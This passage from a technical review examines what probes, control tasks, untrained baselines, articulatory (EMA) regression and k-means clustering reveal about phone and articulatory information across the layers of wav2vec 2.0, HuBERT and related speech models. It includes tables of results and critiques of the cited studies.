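| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 11 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

In both models, accuracy rises by more than 20 points from the end of the convolutions to layer 1, by far the largest gain at any step. Layer 1 is where a frame's vector first takes in information from other frames.

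Phone probes keep improving slowly through HuBERT's layers, with no decline. On wav2vec 2.0 they gain almost nothing after layer 6 and lose ten points between layers 10 and 11, which fits Pasad and colleagues' CCA finding that the model's later layers become more like the input again. Even so, a probe on the last layer does slightly better than one on layer 1, so the last layer still encodes phone information.

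The near-peak range is layers 6 to 12 in HuBERT and layers 4 to 10 in wav2vec 2.0, by the 95% criterion of Rahul and colleagues. Classifiers can therefore read phones almost equally well from seven of the twelve layers in each model.

An average over all phones also hides differences between classes of phones. In Tanibata and colleagues' HuBERT, the layer-9 probe reaches an F1 of 0.82 for nasals and 0.81 for fricatives such as [s], but 0.75 for vowels and 0.71 for stops such as [p].

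### Voicing, frication and nasality

In *Probing Acoustic Representations for Phonetic Properties* (2020), Ma, Ryant and Liberman trained probes to identify both broad classes, such as vowels and fricatives, and the 39 phones of TIMIT. Two later studies of wav2vec 2.0 examined such broad classes layer by layer.

In *Domain-Informed Probing of wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings for Phonetic Features*, English, Kelleher and Carson-Berndsen (2022) averaged the frames within each of 175,232 TIMIT phones. For each layer, they trained an MLP with 200 hidden units to identify the phone, setting aside a quarter of the phones for testing. They then grouped the MLP's answers by manner of articulation (stop, fricative, nasal and so on) and by place, so that mistaking [p] for [t] still counted as correct for manner. Both scores were high around layer 7 and lower in later layers.

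TIMIT labels the silent closure of a stop separately from the burst that follows. At layer 0, the probe mostly confused closures with one another, as expected, since they are all nearly silent. At layer 7, it had begun to confuse the closure of [k] with its burst, and by layer 12 it grouped every closure with its own stop. The layer 12 vector for a silent stretch therefore evidently carries information about the sound that comes next.

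In the follow-up, *Discovering Phonetic Feature Event Patterns in Transformer Embeddings* (2023), the same researchers trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each of three phonological features at each of 13 layers. They trained the probes on averaged phones and tested them on 258,040 single frames from TIMIT's test set. Accuracy was highest at layer 8 for voicing and nasality and at layer 6 for frication (the hiss of sounds like [s] and [f]), and it declined at layer 12 for all three.

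Accuracy can overstate how well a probe detects a rare property. If 5% of frames were nasal, a probe that always predicted "not nasal" would be right 95% of the time. English and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they had not accounted for label imbalance in TIMIT.

English and colleagues also checked whether the probes ever classified a frame as both nasal and fricative, which no English sound is. This happened at least once in 467 of 1,680 recordings, but only 12 times in total at layer 9, mostly where a nasal and a fricative were close together. They suggest that the probes, though trained independently, learned a constraint on which properties can combine. A simpler explanation is that all three labels were looked up from the phone, so any two probes that identify the phone will automatically agree.

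### Aspiration as a test of phonemes

Most labels can't separate phones from phonemes, because the two usually coincide. In *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) used a case where they differ. English speakers often pronounce /b/ at the start of a word without vibrating the vocal folds during the closure, which makes it similar to the unaspirated [p] after [s].

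| | "peak" | "speak" | "beak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | [pʰ] | [p] | [p] |
| Phoneme | /p/ | /p/ | /b/ |

A phonetic probe has to separate "peak" from "beak" and "speak", while a phonemic probe has to group "peak" with "speak" and separate both from "beak". The phonemic probe could use a preceding [s] as a shortcut, since only "speak" has one. Martin and colleagues therefore added a third class of other sounds that follow a word-initial [s], such as the [l] of "sleep", and required the probe to tell all three classes apart. They did the same for /t/ and /d/ and for /k/ and /g/, and averaged the results.

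The recordings are more than 36,000 isolated words and invented words, all read by one person. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which for two classes is the probability that the probe ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

In HuBERT, scores for both contrasts rose from near chance to high within the first few convolutional layers. They dipped at the end of the convolutions, then stayed close to the maximum throughout the Transformer. Martin and colleagues concluded that the model represents both phones and phonemes, starting in its early layers.

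Scores this close to the ceiling can't show which layer is best. To lower the scores, Martin and colleagues compressed each layer to its 16 main directions of variation. They chose that number using other tests, which required the compressed vectors to still distinguish consonants from vowels but not reveal what kind of sound occurred four positions away. With 16 directions, the phonemic contrast was easier to read than the phonetic one in the late convolutional and early Transformer layers, but the gap narrowed in later layers.

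### Automatic labels for Mandarin sub-dialects

Few varieties of speech have hand-labelled corpora such as TIMIT. In *Probing in the Wild*, Shang, Weng and colleagues (2026) used automatic labels instead. They transcribed about three hours of speech in eight regional varieties of Mandarin with Allosaurus, a phone recogniser that is not tied to any one language. They then used PanPhon to convert each phone into plus, minus or zero for each phonological feature. They fitted linear probes to single frames from a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on Mandarin recordings, and tested the probes on new speakers. The macro-F1 scores at layer 7 differed much more for some features than for others.

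| Phonological feature | Beijing | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| labial (made with the lips) | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| strident (noisy, like [s]) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| voice | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| nasal | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| coronal (made with the tongue tip or blade) | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| velaric (clicks) | 0.83 | 0.54 |

The labial score levelled off around layer 3. The nasal score followed a similar pattern for seven of the varieties but fluctuated from layer to layer for Beijing speech. Shang and colleagues conclude that the model handles acoustically salient properties equally well in all varieties, and subtler ones best in the variety closest to its training data.

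The last row of the table casts doubt on this. Shang and colleagues exclude the click feature from their analysis because Mandarin has no clicks, yet it has the largest Beijing advantage. Six other features have suspiciously uniform gaps, between 0.19 and 0.21. One rare label value could be responsible, because with three possible values, a rise of 0.6 in the F1 of one raises the average by 0.2.

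Shang and colleagues argue that recogniser errors don't explain the gap, because such errors would have lowered the scores for all features about equally. They also point out that the probe for a constricted glottis scored highest in Jiang-Huai Mandarin, the one variety that regularly keeps a final glottal stop. This is decent evidence that the labels contain real information about pronunciation, but it doesn't show that the Beijing gap comes from the speech model. A small hand-labelled sample, which they propose as future work, would help to settle that question.

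### Why the best layers disagree

These studies differ on where information about phones is most readable or first becomes readable, naming the convolutional layers and layers 3, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 to 12. Much of the disagreement disappears when we consider how flat the layer-by-layer curves are. In Huo and Dunbar's wav2vec 2.0, layers 6 to 10 are within one percentage point of each other, and another sample of speech could change which is best. Tanibata and colleagues warn that their best layers come from a single training run. At one checkpoint, the best layer led by less than 0.002.

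The difference between layer 6 for frication and layer 8 for voicing may be no larger than this. *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]* (2026) tested WavLM by adding and subtracting vectors instead of training a classifier, and found largely the same trend across layers for every phonological feature.

English and colleagues used a version of wav2vec 2.0 that Facebook had fine-tuned to transcribe speech, and they suggest that fine-tuning caused the decline at layer 12. It can't be the whole cause, because accuracy also falls to 0.74 for the version without fine-tuning in Huo and Dunbar's table. The results for HuBERT's last layers are harder to explain. These layers tie for the best score in Huo and Dunbar's profile, but drop from about 0.75 to 0.72 in Tanibata and colleagues'. Huo and Dunbar tested Facebook's published model on LibriSpeech with a linear probe and measured accuracy. Tanibata and colleagues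 tested a copy they had trained themselves on TIMIT with an MLP and measured macro-F1. Any of these differences could be responsible.

The aspiration probe succeeds in early layers because its task is easier. It separates three classes of sound in one person's carefully read words, with all of a phone's frames averaged, while the phoneme probe has to identify one of 42 phonemes from a single frame of running speech. The aspiration probe can be almost perfect in layers where the phoneme probe is right only half the time.

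### When the probe learns the task by itself

A probe has thousands of parameters and learns from labelled data, so some of its accuracy may reflect what the probe itself has learned rather than what the layer encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect using probes that read ELMo, a language model for text, and labelled each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might have tag 17 wherever it occurred. A probe can only learn this task by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

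| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained a tenth of a point on the real task and could memorise nearly everything. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6%) than the first but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and that the probe uses this to guess the part of speech.

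A control task labels a phone consistently across occurrences, so a probe can use memorised labels on new speech. Rahul and colleagues instead shuffle the labels, giving each occurrence of a phone its own random label. Memorising these doesn't help on new speech, and even a very flexible probe falls to chance.

One weakness of control tasks is that accuracy on them may depend on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74% on a control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task, although other evidence in the paper indicated that the method itself learned little. The paper suggests that control accuracy was high because the representation already encodes word identity. Hewitt and Liang's results are consistent with this, since the same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task at ELMo's first layer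 and 65.2% at its second.

The objection is more serious for phonological features than for phones. If a layer keeps 39 phones in tight, separate clusters, a linear probe can perfectly learn even a property assigned to each phone by coin toss, because a flat boundary can divide 39 points in general position in 768 dimensions into any two groups. High accuracy for voicing might therefore show only that the layer separates the phones. To show that the layer groups them by voicing, the probe would have to do better on voicing than on coin-toss properties, or recognise voicing in phones left out of its training.

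The English and Shang studies include neither test. English and colleagues did run a control that replaced the layer's vectors with random numbers, and accuracy fell below 2% per phone in 2022 and to about chance in 2023. This rules out a probe that succeeds on noise, but not one that identifies the phone and infers voicing from it, since random numbers carry no information about phones.

### Networks that never learned speech

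A probe with good selectivity may still be using information that comes straight from the sound, so Chrupała and colleagues recommend comparing against an untrained model. Their results with this baseline depended on the architecture. In the two recurrent networks, single-frame probes did increasingly well in the higher layers even when the weights were random. In the Transformer, probe performance on the untrained copy stayed flat across layers and clearly below performance on the trained one.

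Chrupała and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two architectures mix information across time. A recurrent layer combines each time step with the one before, so even with random weights it mixes a frame with its immediate past, and each further layer adds more of this mixing. A Transformer layer with random weights mixes all the time steps of the recording at once, which obscures the local sound.

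This reduces the concern that probes would do as well on untrained copies of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) trained probes to tell /l/ from /r/ in TIMIT words, where chance is 50%. The probes reached 62 to 71% on untrained copies of wav2vec 2.0 and 90 to 99% on trained ones. But one of the trained networks had been trained only on 600 hours of non-speech sounds, so a probe can reach 90% on a network that hasn't learned from speech.

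A subtler test did separate that network from the others. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema synthesised sounds halfway between /l/ and /r/ and put them after [t], where English allows only /r/, or after [s], where it allows only /l/. In models trained on English speech, the vectors shifted towards the permitted sound from about layer 4 onwards. The vectors showed no such bias in the untrained network or the one trained on other sounds.

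How much of a probe's score an untrained network can account for also depends on the property being probed. After only 100 training steps, Tanibata and colleagues' probes located phone boundaries with an F1 of 0.65 to 0.68, not far below the final 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.79 for wav2vec 2.0. The score for phoneme identity rose much more with training, from 0.18 to 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.83 for wav2vec 2.0.

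Martin and colleagues used three baselines for aspiration: a HuBERT with random weights, a HuBERT trained on non-speech audio, and a plain spectrogram with 80 frequency bands. In the early convolutional layers, scores for both contrasts rose quickly even with random weights, so this early rise is weak evidence of learning. In the Transformer layers, the random network did far worse than the trained ones, though still better than chance. The network trained on non-speech audio reached ceiling performance, as did the HuBERT trained on speech.

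The advantage of speech training appears only after compression. With 16 directions each, speech-trained HuBERT clearly beat the random network on both contrasts. It also beat the network trained on other sounds, but that comparison is less even because the selection procedure left that network with only 8 directions.

The evidence for the claim about phonemes is weaker. The random network and the one trained on non-speech audio both did better on the phonemic contrast than on the phonetic one. Neither could have learned the categories of English, so the recordings must contain a cue that separates "beak" from "speak". Martin and colleagues suspect that their one speaker pronounced the two stops differently, and propose repeating the test with more speakers. For now, the study supports the view that training on speech makes both contrasts easier to read from a few directions, but it can't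 establish that HuBERT groups [pʰ] and [p] as one phoneme.

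## Predicting measured tongue and lip movements

Measured positions of the tongue and lips are harder for a probe to predict than phonological features looked up from a table, because they vary between instances of the same phone. Linear probes still predict them well, with correlations of around 0.8 in the best-known studies. Those studies conclude that the models infer the movements that produced the sound, but the comparisons with their baselines don't establish this.

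### Electromagnetic articulography

Electromagnetic articulography (EMA) tracks small coils glued inside and around a speaker's mouth. Transmitters near the head create magnetic fields, and the currents induced in the coils reveal their positions. In *FROST-EMA*, Hopponen, Kinnunen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical set-up for recording Finnish and Russian. They glued three coils along the midline of the tongue, one centimetre apart, and four around the lips. Two more coils behind the ears let them subtract head movements.

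Probing studies of English mostly use six coils, placed on the lower incisors (which move with the jaw), upper lip, lower lip, tongue tip, tongue blade and back of the tongue. Each coil gives two coordinates, X for front-back and Y for up-down, so there are twelve curves, or traces. When a speaker says [t], the tongue tip's Y value rises. For [b], the Y values of the two lips get closer together. Rounding the lips for the vowel of "too" moves them forward, which changes their X values.

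None of the six coils records the vocal folds or the soft palate, which lowers to let air through the nose. [p], [b] and [m] therefore look much the same in the twelve traces, and a layer could predict every trace without encoding voicing or nasality.

The recordings are difficult to make. Hopponen and colleagues report that coils and wires make participants lisp, and that saliva can loosen the coils. *Acoustic-to-articulatory Inversion of the Complete Vocal Tract from RT-MRI* (Azzouz, Vuissoz and Laprie, 2026) adds that coils often come off after about 30 minutes, and that there is no guarantee they can be glued back in the same place for another session. The corpora are therefore small. The table lists the recordings that Cho, Mohamed and colleagues (2023) gathered from public sources for *Self-Supervised Models of Speech Infer Universal Articulatory Kinematics*.

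| Corpus | Speech | Speakers | Minutes per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| mngu0 | British English | 1 | 75 |
| MOCHA-TIMIT | British English | 7 | 27 |
| HPRC | American English | 8 | 59 |
| EMA-MAE | English, by 20 Americans and 19 people from Beijing or Shanghai | 39 | 12–17 |
| DKU-JNU-EMA | Mandarin | 4 | 20 |
| MSPKA | Italian | 3 | 47 |

Together they come to 62 speakers and about 25 hours, compared with the 960 hours of LibriSpeech.

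### The linear map and its score

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of Vocal Tract Articulation in Self-Supervised Learning of Speech*, set the method that later studies follow. They reduce the traces to 50 positions a second, one per frame, and rescale each trace to remove its average and spread. A linear map then predicts the twelve positions from the frame's vector:

$$\hat{y}_t = W h_t + b$$

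Here $h_t$ is the layer's vector at frame $t$, $W$ is a matrix with one row per trace, and $b$ holds twelve offsets. Ordinary least squares finds the $W$ and $b$ that minimize the squared error on the training sentences. For a base-size model, $W$ and $b$ together contain 12 × 769 = 9,228 fitted numbers.

On held-out sentences, they compute Pearson's correlation between each predicted trace and the measured one:

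$$r = \frac{\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})(\hat{y}_t-\bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{y}_t-\bar{\hat{y}})^2}}$$

The articulatory score is the average of $r$ over traces and speakers. It depends on how closely the predicted and measured curves match in shape, regardless of their size. If the tongue tip rises 10 mm and the prediction rises 5 mm with the same timing throughout, $r$ is 1. At a correlation of 0.8, the linearly rescaled prediction accounts for 64% of a trace's variance.

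In the 2022 study, Cho and colleagues fitted a separate map for each of eight speakers, one from mngu0 and seven from MOCHA-TIMIT. Coil placement differs between people, and they suspected that this difference matters more than the speaker's identity.

### Scores by model and layer

They compared plain spectral features, a speech recogniser trained on transcripts, and models trained with several kinds of objective, using the best layer of each network. The table gives the reported scores for the main models before and after fine-tuning on transcribed speech.

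| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| HuBERT Base | 0.78 | – |
| HuBERT Large | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| WavLM Large | 0.81 | – |

Models with higher articulatory scores also tended to do better on SUPERB, a benchmark of speech tasks (rank correlation 0.93). The supervised recogniser had a higher articulatory score than self-supervised models of similar size, so training on transcripts evidently also makes articulation easier to predict from a model's representations.

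With layer 11 of HuBERT Large, five minutes of recordings per speaker gave an average of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for all the training data. Cho and colleagues call the five-minute result striking, and it is useful to anyone short of EMA data. But five minutes is already 15,000 frames, and predicting each trace takes only about a thousand weights. One would expect the steep improvement they saw between 20 seconds and five minutes, because the number of frames comes to exceed the number of weights.

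The scores also varied between speakers, from 0.73 to 0.87 with the full data, which Cho and colleagues attribute to unstable measurements. No probe can predict noise from a loose coil, so the highest achievable score is below 1 by an unknown amount.

Across layers, they found two peaks in every model, one near the middle and one a few layers before the end. Pouw (2025), in *Probing exercise*, a notebook from the Interspeech tutorial, repeated the test on wav2vec 2.0 Base with 60 sentences from one American speaker, 50 for training and ten for testing. The notebook labels Y as left-right, whereas Cho and colleagues use it for up-down, so only the front-back traces are comparable. Their average correlations show the same two peaks:

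| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Cho and colleagues say that this pattern exactly matches earlier results for phonemes, but the match is looser for wav2vec 2.0 Base. Both kinds of score fall sharply between layers 10 and 11, but Huo and Dunbar's phone accuracy is flat from layer 6 to layer 10, with no dip at layer 8. The early layers also differ, as layer 0 already reaches 85% of the best articulatory score, while phone accuracy is only 0.51 at the end of the convolutions.

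### Transfer between speakers, languages and dialects

Cho and colleagues reasoned in 2023 that if a model infers how the vocal tract moves, the result shouldn't depend on the language it was trained on, because all humans have much the same anatomy. They tested large models of the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT type trained on English, Mandarin, Korean, French or Dutch, along with two multilingual models, XLS-R and MMS. They filtered out fluctuations above 6 Hz, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2022.

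Every group of models averaged above 0.8, with English models at 0.835, MMS at 0.832 and XLS-R at 0.830. A small advantage for the familiar language remained. For native English speakers, English models scored 0.019 higher than Mandarin models, a statistically significant difference. For people from Beijing and Shanghai speaking English, the two scored practically the same. Since both groups of speakers were speaking English, Cho and colleagues attribute the advantage to pronunciation habits and rule out grammar and meaning.

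A second experiment asked whether different speakers' maps read the same information. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the linear maps fitted to speakers A and B, both from layer 17 of XLS-R. Cho and colleagues fitted a further map $g$, which turns A's twelve predicted positions into B's, and scored the pair on B's speech:

$$\text{transfer}(A \to B) = \mathrm{corr}\big(g(f_A(h)),\ f_B(h)\big)$$

The transfer tests used the 52 speakers whose own maps scored at least 0.8. Transfer scores were around 0.85 or higher within each language or dialect group, and higher still between the Italian and native English speakers. Transfer between American and Chinese speakers of English was lower than within either group. In a test on four men and four women, transfer between genders was no worse than within a gender. The weights of $g$ mostly linked each coil to the same coil in the other speaker, which is consistent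 with $g$ correcting for differences in anatomy and coil placement.

Cho and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models infer a universal basis of articulation, but the formula supports a narrower claim. Both sides of the correlation are predictions computed from the same vectors, not measured positions. A high score does show that the two speakers' maps use nearly the same directions in layer 17, but the maps would also agree if those directions encoded phones or spectral properties. The gender result is weaker than it looks, too, because $g$ is fitted to the target speaker to correct for anatomy.

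Without such a correction, the score drops more when a map is transferred across speakers. In the 2022 study, sharing one map among all speakers lowered the score by 0.05 to 0.11, and testing on a speaker left out of training lowered it by 0.15 to 0.17.

### Finnish and Russian

In June 2026, Pollio San Pedro, Kinnunen and colleagues applied linear probes to data from the 18 bilingual speakers in FROST-EMA (*How Bilingual Are SSL Speech Models?*). They compared five large models that differed in their exposure to the speakers' two languages. wav2vec 2.0 Large, an English model, averaged 0.64. MMS and an XLS-R model fine-tuned on Finnish reached about 0.69, while XLSR-53 reached only 0.62 despite being trained on 53 languages. Scores peaked at intermediate layers and levelled off after about five minutes of training data, as in the English studies.

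Pollio San Pedro and colleagues also trained probes on MMS and tested them on speakers left out of training. Averaged over the ten traces, the probes scored 0.63 in Finnish and 0.56 in Russian for native Finnish speakers, and 0.65 in Russian and 0.64 in Finnish for native Russian speakers. Scores were higher when speakers read aloud than when they described a picture freely. They conclude that the models encode "partially language-agnostic articulatory structure".

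The English model's result partly supports this, since probes can predict Finnish and Russian articulation from a network trained on neither language. But the probes tested on held-out speakers were trained on the same language as those speakers. If the encoding is language-independent, a probe trained on one language should also work on the other, which this study didn't test. The study also had no spectral baseline, so some of the 0.64 may be achievable from spectral features alone.

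Pandey and Kinnunen (2026), in *Beyond Speaker Independence*, ran the missing transfer test on the same corpus. They replaced the linear probe with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the frames in both directions. The table gives correlations for networks trained on Finnish men and tested on speakers outside the training set.

| Input | Other Finnish men | Finnish women | Russian men |
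|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| XLSR-53 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| MMS | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Across all groups, Pandey and Kinnunen report a loss of about 0.05 to 0.10 when the gender changes and 0.10 to 0.20 when the language changes. They write that wav2vec 2.0 and MMS consistently beat MFCCs, the standard spectral summary, but for Russian men MFCCs did better than MMS and nearly as well as wav2vec 2.0. In this comparison, the advantage of the self-supervised input mostly disappears when the language changes.

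That is evidence against a fully language-independent encoding, but it is not decisive. A recurrent network can learn which movements tend to follow which in Finnish and therefore lose accuracy on Russian, even if the layer encodes each position identically in both languages. The data also included only two Russian women. Pandey and Kinnunen used each model's final layer, which is a poor choice for wav2vec 2.0 according to Pouw's figures, and for XLSR-53 according to those of Pollio San Pedro and colleagues. Together, the two Finnish-Russian studies support a partly shared encoding, but the shared part has not yet been measured at the best layers.

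### Vocal tract or convenient acoustics

The shape of the vocal tract determines which frequencies it amplifies, so anything that describes the sound well also carries information about the tongue. *Elastic kernel Ridge regression, with applications in phonetics* (2026) explains that this relation is non-linear and that different vocal-tract shapes can produce similar sounds, which makes it hard to invert. A linear map from a layer's activations to tongue movements therefore works only if the network has already computed the non-linear part of the inversion. The network may represent something like a vocal tract, or it may encode acoustic cues and phone categories, which help it predict masked frames, in such a way that a weighted sum of them happens to track the tongue.

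Cho and colleagues support the first reading by pointing to the gap between spectral features, which averaged 0.66 in 2023, and the best models, at about 0.83. Pouw's front-back traces show a similar gap, with 0.54 for MFCCs and 0.78 for layer 5. The comparison shows that the probe does not merely read the raw spectrum. But Pouw's baseline, for example, gives the probe 13 numbers describing one short window, while the layer gives it 768 numbers that can carry information from the whole sentence.

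The gap between spectral and self-supervised features can close when a stronger model is used with the spectral features. Singh, Illa and Ghosh (2019), in *A comparative study of estimating articulatory movements from phoneme sequences*, trained a bidirectional LSTM on MFCCs from ten Indian speakers of English and reached 0.85. This can't be ranked against the results of Cho and colleagues because the speakers differ, but it shows that plain spectra contain most of the information available from the self-supervised layers. Azzouz and colleagues used 3.5 hours of real-time MRI, which shows the whole vocal tract down to the larynx, from one French speaker. Their recurrent network had a lower overall error with linear cepstral coefficients, another spectral summary, than with HuBERT features, though HuBERT did slightly better on the tongue.

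Phone identity is a more serious rival explanation than raw acoustics. Singh and colleagues also gave their network only the phonemes and their timing, and it still reached 0.82. Adding the MFCCs raised this to 0.88. The network could use the neighbouring phonemes, so it could predict how a [t] before [i] differs from a [t] before the vowel of "too". *Reconstruction of the Vocal Tract from Speech via Phonetic Representations* (2026) reports a similar result from MRI, with an average error of 1.51 mm from MFCCs and 1.61 mm from hand-corrected phone labels alone. Layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT encode the current phone and some information about its neighbours, which may be enough to produce much of the articulatory score. The gains from training on transcripts also fit this explanation. The dip at layer 8, where phone accuracy holds steady, fits it less well, but this is weak evidence because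 Pouw used only ten test sentences.

Cho and colleagues partly anticipate the objection by suggesting that articulatory movement may itself be the natural continuous representation of phonetics, in which case the two readings would be largely the same. *Coding Speech through Vocal Tract Kinematics* (2024), which builds on their findings, encodes speech as 14 articulatory channels and reconstructs the sound from them. This shows that an articulatory description is sufficient for a speech codec, but not that wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT uses one internally.

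Testing an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from the architecture, but neither study by Cho and colleagues includes one, and nor do Pouw or the two Finnish-Russian studies. A network trained on non-speech sounds would be even more informative. Martin and colleagues used both controls for aspiration, and the non-speech HuBERT matched the speech-trained one until they compressed the layers. If a network trained on non-speech sounds also scored about 0.8 on EMA, learning from speech could hardly explain the result. If it scored much lower, phone identity would still be a possible explanation. To test that, researchers could predict each trace from the phone and its neighbours, then check whether the layer predicts the remaining movement better than the spectrum does.

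## Clusters and distances between speech sounds

Probes learn from labels or measurements, so part of their success may come from that training. Researchers can also leave the labels out at first and look at which frames of a layer lie close together. The usual tool is k-means, the algorithm that also produces HuBERT's training targets. The researcher chooses a number of clusters, $K$, and the algorithm starts from $K$ points called centroids. It assigns every frame to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its frames, and repeats these two steps until little changes. This reduces the total squared distance between the frames and their centroids:

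$$\sum_t \lVert h_t - \mu_{z_t} \rVert^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector for frame $t$, $z_t$ is the index of its cluster, and $\mu_{z_t}$ is that cluster's centroid. The phone labels are used only after clustering, to see which phones ended up in which clusters.

### Phone purity, cluster purity and mutual information

Hsu and colleagues used three measures of how well clusters match phones. Suppose k-means sorts 100 frames of three phones into three clusters:

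| Phone | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [i] | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| [n] | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| [m] | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Phone purity is the fraction of frames that are labeled correctly when every frame gets the most common phone in its cluster. Clusters 1 and 2 are labeled [i] and cluster 3 is labeled [n], which is correct for 90 of the 100 frames, so the purity is 0.90.

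Cluster purity is the share of frames that fall in their phone's most common cluster. There are 30 such frames for [i], 30 for [n] and 10 for [m], which makes 70 out of 100, or 0.70. This is lower than the phone purity because [i] is split between two clusters.

Phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI) is the share of the uncertainty about the phone that disappears once the cluster is known:

$$\text{PNMI} = 1 - \frac{H(y \mid z)}{H(y)}$$

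$H(y)$, the entropy of the phone labels, measures uncertainty about the phone and is 1.30 bits here. Clusters 1 and 2 each contain only one phone, so they leave no uncertainty. Cluster 3 leaves 0.81 bits and holds 40% of the frames, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.32 bits and the PNMI is $(1.30 - 0.32)/1.30 \approx 0.75$.

If we merged clusters 1 and 2, cluster purity would rise to 1, but the other two measures wouldn't change. Splitting a cluster can never lower phone purity or PNMI, even if the split is random. If every frame had its own cluster, both would be perfect, while cluster purity would drop to 0.03. Hsu and colleagues therefore warn that phone purity is less meaningful for comparing clusterings with different numbers of clusters, and the same applies to PNMI.

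### Clusters in HuBERT's layers

Hsu and colleagues clustered MFCCs and features from layer 6 of the first-round HuBERT model, using 100 hours of LibriSpeech. The table gives the average PNMI over ten runs.

| Input to k-means | 100 clusters | 500 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 0.253 | 0.287 |
| HuBERT, first round, layer 6 | 0.575 | 0.686 |

With either number of clusters, clustering layer 6 features removes more than twice as much uncertainty about the phone as clustering MFCCs. The amount of speech used to fit k-means makes little difference, since using one hour instead of 100 lowered the PNMI by at most 0.012.

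They also clustered every layer of the base models from both rounds of training. In the first-round model, the clusters matched phones best around layer 6 and much worse in the last few layers. In the second-round model, the match generally improved towards the last layer. In a separate comparison with 500 clusters, PNMI was 0.637 for layer 6 of the first model and 0.704 for layer 9 of the second. The table lists 0.686 for that same layer of the first model with the same number of clusters, so small differences between the paper's tables deserve little weight. A supervised speech recogniser's 8,976 units scored 0.809.

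The second-round profile fits Huo and Dunbar's probe results, in which HuBERT's phone accuracy never declines. However, the second-round model's best layer had slightly lower cluster purity than the first-round model's best layer, so its phones were spread over more clusters.

*An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (2025) tested HuBERT models built with Transformers and with Mamba, an alternative architecture. With 100 clusters, phone purity usually peaked in the middle to late layers, and the trends were similar with 500 and 1,000. The number of clusters therefore seems to affect the scores much more than it affects how they vary across layers.

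### Choosing the number of clusters

In *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders*, Kothari, Gangwar and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of cluster counts. They clustered the outputs of layer 21 of Data2Vec-AQC, a self-supervised model trained on 23 Indian languages, and trained a synthesiser to turn the cluster labels back into speech. The last row below shows how many words a speech recogniser got wrong in the synthesised Bengali.

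| Clusters | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone purity | 0.336 | 0.383 | 0.431 | 0.499 | 0.539 |
| Cluster purity | 0.123 | 0.087 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.049 |
| PNMI | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Word error (%) | 60.4 | 45.7 | 35.3 | 27.5 | 25.1 |

Kothari and colleagues interpret these results as a shift from mixed clusters to ones that align with phonemes. But phone purity and PNMI tend to rise with more clusters anyway. The falling word error is better evidence that finer clusters preserve useful information, though it doesn't show that the clusters correspond to phonemes.

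They also compared the most frequent cluster for particular sounds across Bengali, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. With $K = 500$ clusters, /i/ had the same most frequent cluster in all four languages, but with $K = 10{,}000$ it had a different one in each. The same layer can therefore appear to have one shared category for /i/ or four separate ones, depending on $K$.

Sicherman and Adi (2023), in *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling*, used a score that penalises needless splitting. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of PNMI and its mirror image, the share of uncertainty about the cluster that disappears once the phone is known. On their scale of 0 to 100, the three-phone example scores 68, and merging the two [i] clusters would raise this to 86. These are their results for HuBERT:

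| Clusters | V-measure with phonemes | V-measure with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.49 | 0.73 |
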